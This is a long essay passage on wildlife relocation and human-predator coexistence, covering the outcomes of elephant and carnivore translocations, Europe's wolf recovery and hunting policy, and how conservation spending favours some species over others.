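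### Why animals leave, and what they do next

Many relocated animals try to go home. Conservation Evidence's *Translocate predators away from livestock to reduce human-wildlife conflict* describes a 1970s study in Minnesota in which wolves returned to where trappers had caught them after nine of 15 moves shorter than 64 km, but after none of 20 longer moves. Other wolves have returned from as far as 316 km, though, and bears from 229 km. One South African leopard walked 68 km home in about five weeks and went back to killing livestock. After a second move, of 196 km, he settled and caused no known losses.

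Resident animals may also attack a newcomer. Hyenas killed two of the Namibian cheetahs, and at least two relocated leopards in South Africa died in fights with other leopards. Elephants are not territorial, and Fernando and colleagues saw no fights. The relocated elephants left parks that had plenty of food, water and females, probably because they were trying to return to familiar ground. The relocated males ranged over 1,090 square kilometres on average, compared with 282 for males that had stayed in their home ranges, so they had more chances to run into people.

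Many animals also keep their old habits. In Botswana, biologists followed four leopards that had been relocated for attacking livestock. One went home, and the other three left the reserve and started killing livestock again. People shot all three within six months.

Farmers at the place of capture may get only temporary relief. After leopards were moved off some Namibian farms, the killing of livestock either ended or stopped for 16 to 29 months and then resumed at one to three calves a year, down from five. *An evaluation of large carnivore translocations into free-range environments in Namibia*, a thesis on the same group of 30 carnivores, found that the moves did not end conflict permanently and that landowners made more requests. Few reserves had room for the animals. Removals from farms substantially increased the number of captive cheetahs in Namibia, according to *Cheetahs (Acinonyx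 jubatus) running the gauntlet*, and some programmes stopped taking them in.

### What a success rate measures

Fontúrbel and Simonetti (2011), in *Translocations and human-carnivore conflicts*, put the effectiveness of relocation at 42%. Thomas and colleagues later reported a 66% success rate for 297 large carnivores, but the two figures measure different things, so the higher one does not show that relocation improved. Fontúrbel and Simonetti judged relocation as a way to manage conflict over livestock. Thomas and colleagues counted a move as a success if the animal was alive in the wild after six months, and many of the moves in their sample were meant to restore a population. An animal that kept killing livestock would have counted as a success unless it was recaptured.

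Survival for six months is also weak evidence that a population has been restored. Observers saw only 37% of the animals mating, raising young or associating with the opposite sex, though they must have missed some cases.

The success rate for the Namibian animals depends on how success is defined. A relocation counted as a success if the animal survived for a year, stayed away from the place of capture and killed no more than five head of livestock. Of the 27 animals with known outcomes, 12 (44%) met all three conditions. Fifteen survived the year, so the rate would have been 56% if survival were the only condition.

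Failures also raise the cost of each successful move. Fontúrbel and Simonetti found an average cost of US$3,756 an animal, enough to compensate farmers for up to 30 head of livestock. If 42% of moves work, each success costs nearly $9,000, enough to compensate for up to about 70 head. The median in Namibia was lower, at $2,393 an animal, and tracking accounted for more than half of total spending. Weise and colleagues divided the median by the success rate to get $5,982 per success. Dividing the total cost of $80,681 by the 12 successes gives about $6,700. Neither figure includes the cost of following the animals in the field.

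Missing outcomes can change the result even more. McManus, Faraut and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of leopard translocations in South Africa*, collected records of 60 moves since 1994 but could not establish the outcome of 40. Of the other 20, seven succeeded, three failed, four left the leopard inside its own home range, and six ended in deaths that the researchers considered unrelated to the move. The success rate is 12% if all 60 moves are counted, but 70% if only the ten clear successes and failures are.

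Counting the six deaths as failures gives 44%, which is probably fairer. The researchers treated poaching as a risk that any resident leopard would face equally, yet poachers killed one leopard 13 days after release and another after 16. A leopard on unfamiliar ground is more likely than a resident to encounter a snare. Fontúrbel and Simonetti found that people caused 83% of deaths after relocation.

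### Sri Lanka's elephants

Fernando and colleagues followed their twelve males through 16 moves, because officials relocated some of them more than once. The moves averaged 135 km, and every release was in a national park. For comparison, the researchers tracked twelve males that had stayed in their home ranges, ten of which also caused trouble. Two relocated elephants died of gunshots inside their release parks, and in the other 14 moves the elephant left the park.

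Three elephants headed for home. One, Homey, returned from 48 km away in five days and from 46 km away in 41 days. After a third move, of 162 km, he set off for home again but walked into a town, and people chased him back. He then raided villages around the park until he died of gunshot wounds. Five others wandered. One of them, Brigadier, swam out to sea, and the navy found him five kilometres offshore. Divers put a rope around him and brought him back, but he died six months later after falling into a well. Another four settled near the parks, where most of them raided crops. One of these patrolled an electric fence for months before he broke through it.

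The relocated elephants killed five people and those that were not moved killed nobody, although the researchers tracked both groups for similar lengths of time. If both groups were equally dangerous and the deaths were independent, the chance that relocated elephants would cause all five would be about 4%. The evidence is weaker if one elephant killed several people. Officials also tend to relocate an elephant after a serious incident, so these males may have been more dangerous to begin with. But they killed people at about ten times the national average rate for adult males, and four of the twelve entered major towns, while none of the other elephants did.

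Relocation was meant to protect the elephants as well. Five of the twelve that were moved died, four within about eight months and the fifth, Homey, after 15 months. Their death rate was 0.44 per elephant per year, compared with 0.10 for the males that stayed.

### The leopards of Junnar

In Junnar, a farming area in the Indian state of Maharashtra, leopards live among villages and hide in tall crops such as sugarcane. In the early 2000s forest officials trapped many of them and released them in forests elsewhere. The ecologist Vidya Athreya and colleagues reported in 2011 that leopard attacks on people rose from about four a year before the programme to about 17 a year after it began.

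Officials may trap more leopards when attacks are already rising, so the timing alone does not prove that the releases caused the increase. But the attacks clustered near the release sites, which is hard to explain if relocation played no part. Capture is stressful, and release elsewhere leaves a leopard among unfamiliar people and places. The programme may therefore have increased the danger from leopards that had lived near people for years, and it moved that danger to villages that had not requested the animals.

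### Kasungu

Kasungu National Park in Malawi had about 1,000 elephants in the early 1980s, but poachers reduced them to fewer than 50. Better policing brought the number back to 121 by 2020. Liwonde, a much smaller park in the south, had as many as 1,000 elephants, and they were destroying its baobab trees. In July 2022 Malawi's parks department moved 263 elephants from Liwonde to Kasungu to relieve the first park and restock the second. The International Fund for Animal Welfare (IFAW), a charity, provided money and technical help.

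bioGraphic's *The Wild Elephant in the Room* (2025) reports that only 47 km of Kasungu's boundary had a fence when the elephants arrived. About 220 km was open, much of it beside farms in Malawi and Zambia. Within 24 hours two bulls walked out of the park and trampled two men to death. Mike Labuschagne, who had managed the park's field operations for IFAW, had resigned six months earlier because IFAW had not taken precautions he wanted, including a complete fence.

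Labuschagne then founded the Warm Heart Initiative, whose volunteers had recorded 13 deaths by October 2025. In November, Daily Maverick reported a total of at least 15. Kasungu's original elephants could have caused some of these deaths, but some farmers in Zambia had never seen an elephant before 2022.

Warm Heart puts the damage at more than $4 million across 1,600 households, or about $2,500 each. That is over three years' income for someone living on $2.15 a day, and more than 70% of Malawians live on less. A Zambian official told bioGraphic that poachers had killed at least 50 elephants since the move, and a farmer said that villagers had started poisoning them. Poor farmers have also butchered elephants for food, according to *Zambian villagers turn to eating elephants that ate crops* (Stoddard, 2025). The director of Malawi's parks department says that the elephants have settled down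 and that complaints are now rare, but about 40 villagers who met bioGraphic's reporter in January 2025 disagreed. In October 2026, staff were still fitting collars to help prevent conflict, according to *Elephant Collaring To Help Reduce Human-Elephant Conflict In Kasungu* (Topola, 2026).

In December 2024 the British law firm Leigh Day, acting for ten villagers, sent IFAW a letter before claim, a formal step before a lawsuit. Doughty Street Chambers' *Malawi communities impacted by elephant translocation taking legal action* lists allegations of negligence, nuisance and breaches of constitutional rights. The villagers mainly want IFAW to help make their communities safe, and have instructed Leigh Day to go to the High Court in England if IFAW refuses.

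The dispute is partly about who was in charge. IFAW's *Statement on Leigh Day allegations* calls the claims false, describes the move as a sovereign act of Malawi's government, and argues that any case should be heard in Malawi. IFAW denies ever having managed the park, but bioGraphic reports that the agreement for an $8 million American grant gave IFAW managerial responsibilities. The charity has since helped to fence about half the park's boundary. It intends to leave the Zambian side unfenced so that elephants can move between parks.

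### Whom relocation serves

Critics suspect that officials choose relocation because it spares the public the sight of killing, and there is good evidence for this. Massei and colleagues trace the growing demand for relocation to public concern about lethal methods, and Fernando and colleagues say public and political pressure drives it in Sri Lanka. At Liwonde, the government rejected contraception and would not send elephants abroad, and everyone involved wanted to avoid a cull. In Namibia, public supporters covered 65% of the cost of moving the carnivores, and they would probably have given much less to have them shot.

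This motive would also explain why so few agencies check the results. An official who wants to calm angry villagers without shooting an elephant has succeeded once the elephant is taken away. But a shortage of money could also explain it. *Conservation translocations* (2020), a review of 293 projects, lists monitoring difficulties and lack of funding among the problems managers reported most often.

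Some relocations do not fit the critics' account. South African agencies and charities moved many leopards in secret, partly because farmers resent leopards, so these moves did little to reassure the public. Farmers who ask for a leopard's removal may not care whether it lives. Sometimes people move animals simply because they want more of them at the release site.

When animals are moved to places where people already live, however, the people there often kill them instead. Gunshots killed four of the five Sri Lankan elephants that died, out of sight of the people who had wanted them spared. Relocation gives some relief to villagers near the capture site and the officials who answer to them, but it harms the animals and the people near the release site, who often had no say.

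Relocation has done far more good when people have used it to rebuild a population. It returned wolves to Yellowstone, and it helped save the southern white rhino, which hunters had reduced to fewer than 100 in South Africa by about 1900. From the 1960s wardens sent surplus rhinos to other reserves, and by 2012 there were about 20,000. Even animals that have caused trouble can found a population. In 1993 and 1994, managers in Zimbabwe took 17 cheetahs that had been killing livestock on ranches and released them in Matusadona National Park, which had no cheetahs. Four years later the park had at least 17, including four cubs.

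These animals went to places with few or none of their own kind, where people were willing to protect them. African Parks, a charity that runs reserves for governments, told bioGraphic that all five of its elephant moves between two Malawian reserves had succeeded. That is the charity's own assessment, and results of such moves are seldom published. Chris Thouless of Save the Elephants, a research charity, found 13 large elephant relocations in Africa since 2016, but he knows of only one case since 2013 in which anyone shared what happened after release. African Parks recommends electric fences around Malawi's parks. Kasungu had plenty of room for more elephants, but most of its boundary was open to farmland.

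## Living beside dangerous animals, and who pays

Europe's wolves are the largest recent test of whether people and big predators can share ordinary farmland. *Continuing recovery of wolves in Europe* (Di Bernardi, Chapron and colleagues, 2025) estimates that at least 21,500 wolves lived there by 2022, in every mainland country except Monaco, San Marino and Vatican City. The number had grown by more than half in ten years, and Germany went from one pack in 2000 to 184 in 2022. It helped that forests had grown back, people had moved to cities, deer were plentiful, and the law had stopped most hunting.

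About 19,000 of these wolves live in the European Union, where they kill about 56,000 of the 279 million livestock each year, or one animal in 5,000. That is about three animals per wolf, whereas Bailey said each wolf in New Mexico killed about a hundred cattle a year. European governments pay €17 million a year in compensation, roughly €300 for each animal killed. Attacks on people are extremely rare.

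The average risk is low partly because the 279 million include livestock in places without wolves. Most of the animals lost graze in the open, and about two thirds are sheep and goats. Tierschutz Austria (2025), an animal welfare group that wants wolves to keep strict protection, puts the share of EU sheep and goats affected at 0.07%. A low average does little to lessen the harm to a farmer who loses twenty sheep in one night.

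### Fences, dogs and herders

In 2022 German states spent about €18 million on protecting herds from attacks and about €0.6 million on compensation, so compensation alone greatly understates the cost of coexistence.

An electric fence gives a wolf a painful shock when it touches the wire with its nose, and wolves that get one tend to keep away. The fence fails if long grass drains the current or a dip in the ground leaves a gap, so the farmer must keep checking it. It may be impossible to build on steep mountain pasture. Di Bernardi and colleagues conclude that properly built electric fences work, but want more evidence. They also cite an analysis in which damage usually rose when wolves returned to an area, then fell as farmers protected their livestock.

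Elsewhere, the basic protection is to pen livestock at night. *Human‐Carnivore Conflicts and Associated Economic Losses* counted 2,114 livestock lost to six kinds of predator around a forest in western Ethiopia between 2019 and 2021. Hyenas took the most, and the study lists poor husbandry among the likely causes of the losses.

Guard dogs grow up with the flock and bark at or confront anything that approaches it. A dog costs about €2,000 a year to keep, judging by German subsidies, and a large flock needs several. Some dogs threaten hikers, and wolves sometimes kill the dogs.

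Herders can watch their livestock, pen them at night and scare predators away. In Idaho, Suzanne Stone and colleagues spent seven years comparing two neighbouring areas, one where herders used dogs, lights, noise and lines of flags, and one where they did not. Wolves killed sheep at 3.5 times the rate in the unprotected area. The researchers did not choose the areas at random. The herders also used the methods together, so nobody can tell which ones worked. The main cost is wages, which few sheep farms can afford without a subsidy.

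Good trials are rare for all these methods. In 2016 Adrian Treves, Miha Krofel and Jeannine McManus searched for tests of predator control in Europe and North America and found only 12 that met a basic scientific standard. Non-lethal methods reduced attacks on livestock in four of five tests and had no effect in the other. Killing predators reduced attacks in two of seven tests, had no effect in three and was followed by more attacks in two. Only two of the 12 tests assigned the treatment at random. One tested guard dogs and the other flags hung from a rope, and both methods worked. But wolves lose their fear of the flags within a couple of months, so flags suit a lambing season better than a whole year.

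Farmers may not want herd protection even when it works. BUND, a German environmental group that considers it a success, admits that the practice still meets resistance. A farmer who puts up fences does extra work every day because other people wanted wolves back.

### Paying for losses, and paying for live animals

Compensation spreads the cost of an attack across all taxpayers. It usually requires a carcass that an inspector can attribute to a predator, so it doesn't cover animals that vanish, and it tends to exclude indirect losses such as lighter calves and fewer pregnancies. Colorado, which began releasing wolves in 2023, does accept claims for missing animals and these indirect losses. In 2025 it agreed to pay two ranching businesses about $340,000, much of it for such claims.

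Many of the harms from living near dangerous animals never lead to a compensation claim. In October 2026 an applicant in western Finland asked permission to shoot one wolf. The file, Suomen riistakeskus' *Poikkeuslupa riistanisäkkäille* (2026), puts the damage since 2020 at €50,780. The applicant adds that people have practically stopped hunting with dogs in the area, that the town of Kurikka has arranged transport so children can get to school safely, and that parents in a neighbouring district drive their children themselves.

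Compensation may not make people like predators more, either. Lisa Naughton-Treves and colleagues surveyed rural people in Wisconsin and found in 2003 that those paid for animals lost to wolves were no more tolerant of wolves than those who had lost animals and were not paid.

A government can instead pay for living predators. Sweden gives reindeer-herding communities 200,000 kronor (about $20,000) for each wolverine litter that inspectors find on their grazing land, however many reindeer the wolverines kill. Herders keep the full payment if they protect their reindeer, but lose it if they kill a breeding female. Jens Persson and colleagues reported in 2015 that the number of wolverines had more than doubled in about a decade. There was no similar population without payments to compare it with, so the payments may not explain all of the growth. The scheme depends on inspectors finding the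 litters every year and on a community that can share out the money.

### Shooting the offender

The seemingly fair compromise of killing only the animals that attack livestock is hard to carry out, because hunters can seldom tell which wolf was responsible. Germany's new law, the Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Änderung des Bundesjagdgesetzes und zur Änderung des Bundesnaturschutzgesetzes* (2026), defines the offender loosely. If an official expert finds that a wolf attacked livestock despite reasonable protection, hunters may shoot a wolf within 20 km of the attack during the next six weeks, without a permit. They must stop once they have killed one.

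A circle of that size covers about 1,260 square kilometres. A German pack typically occupies around 200, so the circle has room for about six packs, and the wolf that is killed may come from one that has never attacked a sheep. But the rule gives farmers a reason to put up fences, because they cannot use it unless they have reasonable protection in place.

### From strict protection to hunting quotas

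Until 2025, most EU countries could allow people to kill wolves only in exceptional cases. In December 2024, members of the Bern Convention, a wildlife treaty that also covers countries outside the EU, accepted an EU proposal to move the wolf from "strictly protected" to "protected". Euronews (2024) reported that conservationists called the decision political rather than scientific. The change took effect in March 2025, and that June the EU changed its own law to match, in the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2025/1237* (2025).

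Governments may now open a regular wolf hunt, but they must keep the species at "favourable conservation status", which roughly means a population secure enough to last. They may also keep strict protection. They have until 15 January 2027 to bring their laws into line. By December 2025 opponents had challenged the change in the EU's highest court, according to the Lifescape Project's *Wolf Series Part 2* (2025).

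Last winter Finland held its first quota hunt in ten years, and hunters shot 81 of the 100 wolves permitted. This winter's quota is 116, according to Ilkka-Pohjalainen's *Sudenmetsästyksen kiintiö nousee* (2026). In Tiedonantaja's *WWF* (2026), the conservation group WWF objects that last winter's hunt had already stopped the population growing and that the ministry now wants to shrink it. WWF also argues that a species officially classed as endangered in Finland cannot be at favourable status. In *Susien metsästys ei kestävää* (2026), Finland's main conservation association, Suomen luonnonsuojeluliitto, calls the policy a return to persecution.

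Germany's law took effect on 2 April 2026. It allows hunters to shoot wolves from July to October where wolves are at favourable status and the authorities have drawn up a management plan. *Bundestag schafft Möglichkeit zur effizienten Regulierung des Wolfes* (2026), a press release from the farmers' association Deutscher Bauernverband, justified the law partly by claiming that wolf numbers were still growing unchecked. The official count in *Amtliche Monitoringdaten*, published in November 2026 by the federal wolf documentation centre (DBBW), contradicts this. It recorded 238 packs in the year to April 2026 and only slight growth for the second year running, before regular hunting began.

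Brandenburg, the state with the most wolf territories (64), brought in its plan on 19 November. *Brandenburg nimmt den Wolf ins Jagdrecht* (2026), by the campaign group Wolfsschutz-Deutschland, calls it a blanket licence to shoot. For now, though, the state is allowing hunters to kill at most ten "problem" wolves, according to Euronews' *Brandenburg legfeljebb tíz „problémás” farkas kilövését engedélyezi* (2026).

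Other governments have used the new freedom differently. Lower Austria made the wolf a game species in February 2026 but kept a year-round closed season, with exceptions for problem wolves, according to the anti-hunting site Wild beim Wild (2026). Sweden has set 220 wolves as a sufficient population, but the European Commission doubts that this is enough, according to Johansson's *EU upprepar kritik mot Sveriges vargpolitik* (2026). Switzerland, which is outside the EU, had begun killing wolves before they did any damage, while the treaty still strictly protected them. Wild beim Wild's *Wolf in Europe* counts 92 killed this way in the 2024/25 season.

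### Whether some killing raises tolerance

Hunters' groups say legal killing helps wolves in the long run. The European hunters' federation, FACE, argues in *Wolf Management in Europe* that more flexible management could reduce conflict and make rural people more willing to accept wolves, but it offers no data. If FACE is right, poaching should fall once the government allows some legal killing.

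Between 1995 and 2012, the authorities in Wisconsin and Michigan gained and lost the power to cull wolves several times, which allows a rough test of how legal culling affects poaching. Guillaume Chapron and Adrian Treves reported in 2016 that wolf numbers grew by about 16% a year without culling powers and 12% with them, after accounting for the wolves that officials killed. They inferred that poaching had increased when culling was allowed, perhaps because people took the policy to mean that wolves were worth less. Other biologists replied that growth could have slowed because wolves were running out of empty habitat.

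A Swedish study suggests the opposite. Olof Liberg and colleagues reported in 2020 that fewer territorial wolves disappeared without explanation when legal culling was heavier, and they attributed most such disappearances to poachers. Neither study observed poaching directly, and legal killing may reduce it in some places and increase it in others. German data cannot settle the question yet. Wild beim Wild's *Wolf monitoring* (2026) reports nine illegal killings in Germany in the year to April 2026, but almost all of that year came before the new law, and such counts miss carcasses that poachers hide.

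Tolerance also doesn't closely follow the amount of damage. Some communities in northwestern Spain and Albania regard losing horses to wolves as normal, while in Sweden the loss of about ten hunting dogs a year to wolves causes intense conflict. Pettersson, a researcher at the University of York, argues that fair management and the trust of the people most affected matter more than whether hunting is legal. This explanation fits the Spanish and Swedish cases better than the number of losses does, though nobody has tested it in a trial.

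### India

Many people in India die because they live alongside dangerous animals. Elephants killed 629 people in the year to March 2024, by the government's count. India has about 22,400 elephants, so that is one death for every 36 elephants, compared with one for every 250 hippos in Africa. Tigers killed about 50 to 110 people a year from 2020 to 2024.

Leopards live among even more people. Vidya Athreya and colleagues set camera traps in Akole, a farming valley in Maharashtra, and reported in 2013 that it had about five adult leopards per 100 square kilometres and more than 300 people per square kilometre. Europe's permanent wolf range averages about 37 people per square kilometre. The leopards ate mostly domestic animals, especially dogs, and rarely attacked people. Leopards elsewhere in the state have been more dangerous, including in places where officials had not released captured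 ones. In the autumn of 2025, leopards killed three people around one village in Pune district within about three weeks. Residents blocked a highway, and officials had a leopard shot.

Religion is one reason people put up with dangerous animals. Many Hindus revere elephants, and some communities in Maharashtra worship a big-cat deity called Waghoba. But the law also forbids villagers to kill these animals without official permission, and most families could not afford to move away. Some villagers poison tigers or electrocute elephants, so the animals' survival is weak evidence that everyone living beside them has agreed to the risk. Since 2023, India's central government has offered families one million rupees, about $12,000, when a wild animal kills a relative.

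### Who bears the cost

A single attack on livestock can do far more financial harm to a farmer in Tanzania than to one in Sweden. *The unequal burden of human-wildlife conflict* (Braczkowski, O'Bryan and colleagues, 2023) compared the value of one 250 kg calf with average yearly income in 133 countries where large carnivores live. Losing the calf would cost 4% of one person's yearly income in developed countries and 32% in developing ones. In eight countries, including Mozambique, Malawi and Cambodia, it would cost more than a year's income.

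Lions and snow leopards live mainly where losing livestock hurts people most. One calf is worth at least a quarter of a person's yearly income across 78% of the lion's range and 89% of the snow leopard's, but only 8% of the wolf's. These figures don't measure how often predators kill livestock, and they use average incomes rather than those of herders. But records of actual losses also suggest a heavy burden. Families in one national park in Bhutan lost an average of 17% of their yearly income per person to tigers and leopards, and people beside Tanzania's Serengeti lost more than 19% to leopards and lions.

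Costs and benefits also fall on different people within rich countries. One study that Di Bernardi and colleagues cite suggests that wolves in France save €2.4 to €7.8 million a year by eating deer and boar that would otherwise cause road accidents. France pays €4.2 million a year in compensation for wolf damage, so the country as a whole may roughly break even. But drivers get the savings, while shepherds lose sheep and do extra work.

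Rich countries often have less room for dangerous animals than poorer ones, though they should have the most if tolerance grew with wealth because others bear the risk. The Nordic countries and Austria are the only places in Europe that appear to have held down their recovering wolf populations, while Romania and Bulgaria, which are much poorer, each have more than 1,000 wolves. In 2017 Peter Lindsey and colleagues ranked 152 countries by how much land they leave to large mammals, how much of it they protect, and how much they spend on conservation relative to their economies. The top five were Botswana, Namibia, Tanzania, Bhutan and Zimbabwe.

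Wealth seems to help when it reaches the people who live with the animals. Yadvendradev Jhala and colleagues reported in 2025 that India's tigers had spread into land they share with about 60 million people, mostly in districts that were better off or earned money from tigers. Tigers tended to be missing from the poorest districts and those with armed conflict. *Livestock Depredation by Large Carnivores and Human–Wildlife Conflict* reports that people who depend on livestock in two districts of Balochistan, Pakistan, view predators negatively, and that the area earns nothing from tourism.

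Distance from the animal may matter more than wealth. In 2020 Colorado's voters approved the return of wolves by 51% to 49%. The winning margin came from cities such as Denver and Boulder, while most counties in the west of the state, where officials later released the wolves, voted against it. But some people who live near predators defend them. The German state of Baden-Württemberg had only four wolves in a recent count. When its government planned to kill one that kept approaching hikers, locals named him Grindi and protested, DW reports.

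## Which creatures people choose to spare

People defended Colombia's hippos and the German wolf Grindi, but most endangered animals have few defenders. Donald Coursey, a public policy researcher at the University of Chicago, asked Americans how important it was to save each of 247 endangered or threatened animals. High Country News reports that bald eagles, whooping cranes and grizzly bears ranked highest, and rats, bats, beetles and mussels ranked lowest.

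### What people find appealing

People are more willing to spare animals that resemble humans. In a 2019 study by Aurélien Miralles and colleagues, about 3,500 people looked at pairs of photographs and chose the creature whose feelings they understood better, or the one they would sooner save from death. The longer ago a species' ancestors split from those of humans, the less often people chose it.

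An animal's beauty, or the disgust it provokes, can matter more to people than how closely it resembles them. In a 1978 survey by the social ecologist Stephen Kellert, butterflies were among the animals Americans liked best, and cockroaches and mosquitoes were among those they liked least, though all three are insects. Respondents disliked rats, which are mammals like humans, about as much as mosquitoes.

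Rarity attracts people too. Elena Angulo and Franck Courchamp found in 2009 that visitors to a website waited longer for a slideshow when they thought it would show rare species. But rarity also raises the price that collectors and poachers can get, so it can endanger an animal as well as protect it. Usefulness doesn't reliably protect animals either. Bison were valuable, and hunters nearly wiped them out. Indian farmers poisoned vultures without realising how much they depended on the birds.

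These traits are hard to separate, because a lion is large, handsome, familiar and a mammal, but experiments can show that together they raise money. Shreedhar and Mourato (2018) tested what economists call the charismatic megafauna effect, the tendency to give more for places with large, popular animals. According to Faunalytics' summary, *Seeing Red, Acting Green*, 564 people watched videos about threatened wildlife, and those whose video featured lions were more likely to donate.

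### What Americans spend on endangered species

Under the Endangered Species Act of 1973, American agencies must report what they spend on each species they protect, so researchers can compare spending on a species with how endangered it is. The economists Metrick and Weitzman (1996) did this for vertebrates in *Patterns of Behavior in Endangered Species Preservation*. They separated "scientific" traits, such as how endangered a species was and whether it had close relatives, from "visceral" ones, such as its length and whether it was a mammal, bird, reptile, amphibian or fish. They estimated each trait's effect on spending with the others held constant, and found that the visceral traits mattered much more than the scientific ones.

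Harvard Magazine's *The Noah's Ark Problem* (1999) reports that between 1989 and 1991, governments spent $12.6 million on grizzly bears in several western states, although the species was safe in Alaska and Canada. They spent less than $10,000 on the sand skink, a small Florida lizard with no close relatives that was at risk of extinction.

In *Decision-Making in Endangered Species Management*, Borck repeated the analysis with data up to 1997. The first stage is the decision to put a species on the protected list. Since 1982, officials have had to make that decision on scientific grounds alone. For imagined animals about 55 centimetres long and in equal danger, the chance of being on the list was 72% for a bird, 64% for a reptile, 59% for a mammal, 38% for a fish and 17% for an amphibian. Among species listed after the 1982 rule, length no longer made a clear difference, but the kind of animal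 still did.

Size had a greater effect on spending. In Borck's basic model, an animal ten times as long as another received about 4.5 times as much money. Species in less danger also received more. The Nature Conservancy, a private conservation group, ranks species from 1 (critically imperiled) to 5 (secure), and spending nearly doubled with each step towards 5. The table shows some of the extremes.

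| Species | Danger rank (1 is worst) | Average yearly spending, 1989–97, in 1990 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Sockeye salmon | 1 | $19,858,000 |
| Northern spotted owl | 3 | $13,605,000 |
| Florida manatee | 2 | $4,099,000 |
| Bachman's warbler | 1 | $4,120 |
| Florida salt marsh vole | 1 | $1,360 |
| Clear Creek gambusia (a small fish) | 1 | $760 |

Some of this pattern has innocent explanations. Large animals need more land, and money can do little for a species nobody can find. Bachman's warbler was probably extinct by the time agencies were spending $4,120 a year on it. Metrick and Weitzman suggested that their measures of appeal were too crude. If people look after popular animals early, those animals will tend to be both safer and better funded, so safety will appear to attract money when the real cause is popularity.

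Appeal also doesn't explain which species get the most money. Salmon and steelhead trout on the West Coast take about half of the roughly $1.2 billion that the United States now spends each year on threatened species, according to Fortune (2024), though few people find them cuddly. The Virginia fringed mountain snail got $100 in 2020. Salmon are valuable to fishing fleets and anglers, and they share their rivers with large dams. Borck found that a species whose protection conflicted with economic development received about four times as much money as one whose protection did not. Officials were supposed to use such conflicts only to break ties between species of equal priority. In practice, a species with a conflict and the lowest priority had higher expected funding than one with the highest priority and no conflict. Some of that money presumably goes toward reducing what the conflict costs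 dam operators and loggers.

Moore, Stokes and colleagues, in *Noah's Ark in a Warming World*, revisited the question using spending from 1993 to 2016 and added the plants and invertebrates that the earlier studies had left out. They found no clear favourites among the vertebrates, but much lower spending on plants and invertebrates. Other things equal, a plant or an invertebrate received less than a fifth as much as an amphibian, the group that had seemed neglected in the earlier studies. They expect the government to spend $108 million in today's money on an average bird over its first hundred years on the list, and $3.5 million on an average plant.

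In this study, species received about 15% more money for each step up the government's three-point scale of threat. Moore and colleagues also accounted for how much land each species occupies and found that widespread species received more. This may partly explain the older finding that danger reduced funding, since a species confined to one spring is in great danger but offers little to spend money on. The researchers also measured fame by counting how often each species' name appeared in books. More famous species got more money, but a typical rise or fall in fame changed a species' funding by only about 0.5%, or $200 for the median species.

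Outside the United States the gap is just as wide. Benoit Guénard and colleagues reported in 2025 on some 14,600 conservation projects over 25 years. About 83% of the money went to vertebrates and less than 0.2% to fungi and algae. Species that biologists classed as being of "least concern" received 29% of the money, while only about 6% of the species known to be threatened received any. The evidence for a bias towards vertebrates is therefore strong, but the well-known evidence that officials prefer pretty vertebrates to plain ones is weaker and has not held up well in newer data.

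Lack of knowledge deepens the bias, because a species can go on a protected list only after somebody has checked whether it is in danger. Moore and colleagues note that biologists have not assessed the danger to about 60% of the North American species and subspecies in their main database, nearly all of them invertebrates, plants and fungi.

### How attitudes have moved

In 2014 Kelly George and colleagues asked a new sample of Americans about many of the animals in Kellert's survey. The order had changed little, with mosquitoes and cockroaches still near the bottom, but people had come to like several once-unpopular animals more, including bats, sharks and vultures. The share who liked wolves had risen by 42% and the share who liked coyotes by 47%. Kellert's team had interviewed people in person and George's used an online panel, which may have affected the answers. If the change of method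 explained the gains, however, the scores of most animals would probably have risen, but the gains were concentrated among predators and scavengers.

Michael Manfredo, Tara Teel and colleagues at Colorado State University think this is part of a broader change in values. They distinguish *domination*, the view that wildlife exists mainly for people to use, from *mutualism*, the view that animals belong to one's own community and deserve care. Their surveys ask people how strongly they agree, for example, that humans should manage wildlife for human benefit, or that all living things are one big family. Almost 44,000 Americans responded in 2017 and 2018. About 35% were mutualists and 28% were "traditionalists", who score high on domination and low on mutualism. Another 21% scored high on both, and 15% on neither. In 19 western states that the team had also surveyed in 2004, the share of traditionalists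 had fallen by about six percentage points and that of mutualists had risen by about five.

Manfredo and colleagues attribute the shift to modernisation. As people grow richer, move to cities and spend longer in school, fewer of them hunt, farm or fear predators. They meet animals mainly as pets or on a screen, and people readily attribute thoughts and feelings like their own to animals that don't threaten them. States with higher incomes, more education and larger urban populations do have more mutualists, and support for killing wolves is lower in states with more mutualists.

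This explanation is plausible, but comparing states cannot prove it. Rich, urban states also differ from poor, rural ones in politics, religion and age, and people who already feel close to animals may prefer to live in cities. Fourteen years is also a short time to observe a change that should take generations.

People can also express goodwill towards animals in a survey without giving anything up. Most Americans who had warmed to wolves by 2014 lived far from any. Sabrina Dressel and colleagues combined European surveys from 1976 to 2012 and found that people's attitudes to wolves got worse the longer they had lived alongside them, while attitudes to bears improved. If mutualism depends on distance from dangerous animals, their return could weaken it.

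### Killing some animals to save others

People who value a species may be more willing to kill animals that threaten it than people who value each individual animal. Managers on Santa Cruz Island, off California, had to choose which animals to kill and which to relocate. The island has its own subspecies of fox, about the size of a house cat. Its population fell from well over a thousand in the early 1990s to fewer than a hundred a decade later, because golden eagles had moved in from the mainland and were eating the foxes. The eagles could stay because they could eat the piglets of feral pigs all year round. The insecticide DDT had also wiped out the island's bald eagles, which eat mostly fish and might have driven golden eagles away.

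The National Park Service and the Nature Conservancy, which share Santa Cruz Island, treated the two species behind the foxes' decline very differently. Biologists trapped more than 40 golden eagles on Santa Cruz and neighbouring islands and released them in northern California. Hunters from a New Zealand company killed 5,036 pigs in 411 days in 2005 and 2006, for about $5 million, or $1,000 a pig. Other staff bred foxes in captivity and brought back bald eagles. The foxes recovered to more than 2,000, and in 2016 the government took them off the endangered list.

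Federal law protects golden eagles, they are native to California, and 40 birds are far easier to move than 5,000 pigs. Ranchers on the mainland did not want pigs that might carry disease. The pigs were also digging up rare plants and the archaeological remains of Chumash villages, and moving only the eagles would not have stopped that. Likeness to humans cannot explain the choice to spare the eagles, since pigs are much more closely related to humans. Franck Courchamp, Rosie Woodroffe and Gary Roemer warned in 2003 that if managers removed the pigs before the eagles, hungry eagles would turn to the last foxes, and that managers might have to shoot eagles they could not catch. Managers never shot any, and the foxes survived.

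Animal welfare campaigners went to court for the pigs and lost. But culling the herd every year instead would probably have killed more pigs in total, because culled pig populations grow back quickly.

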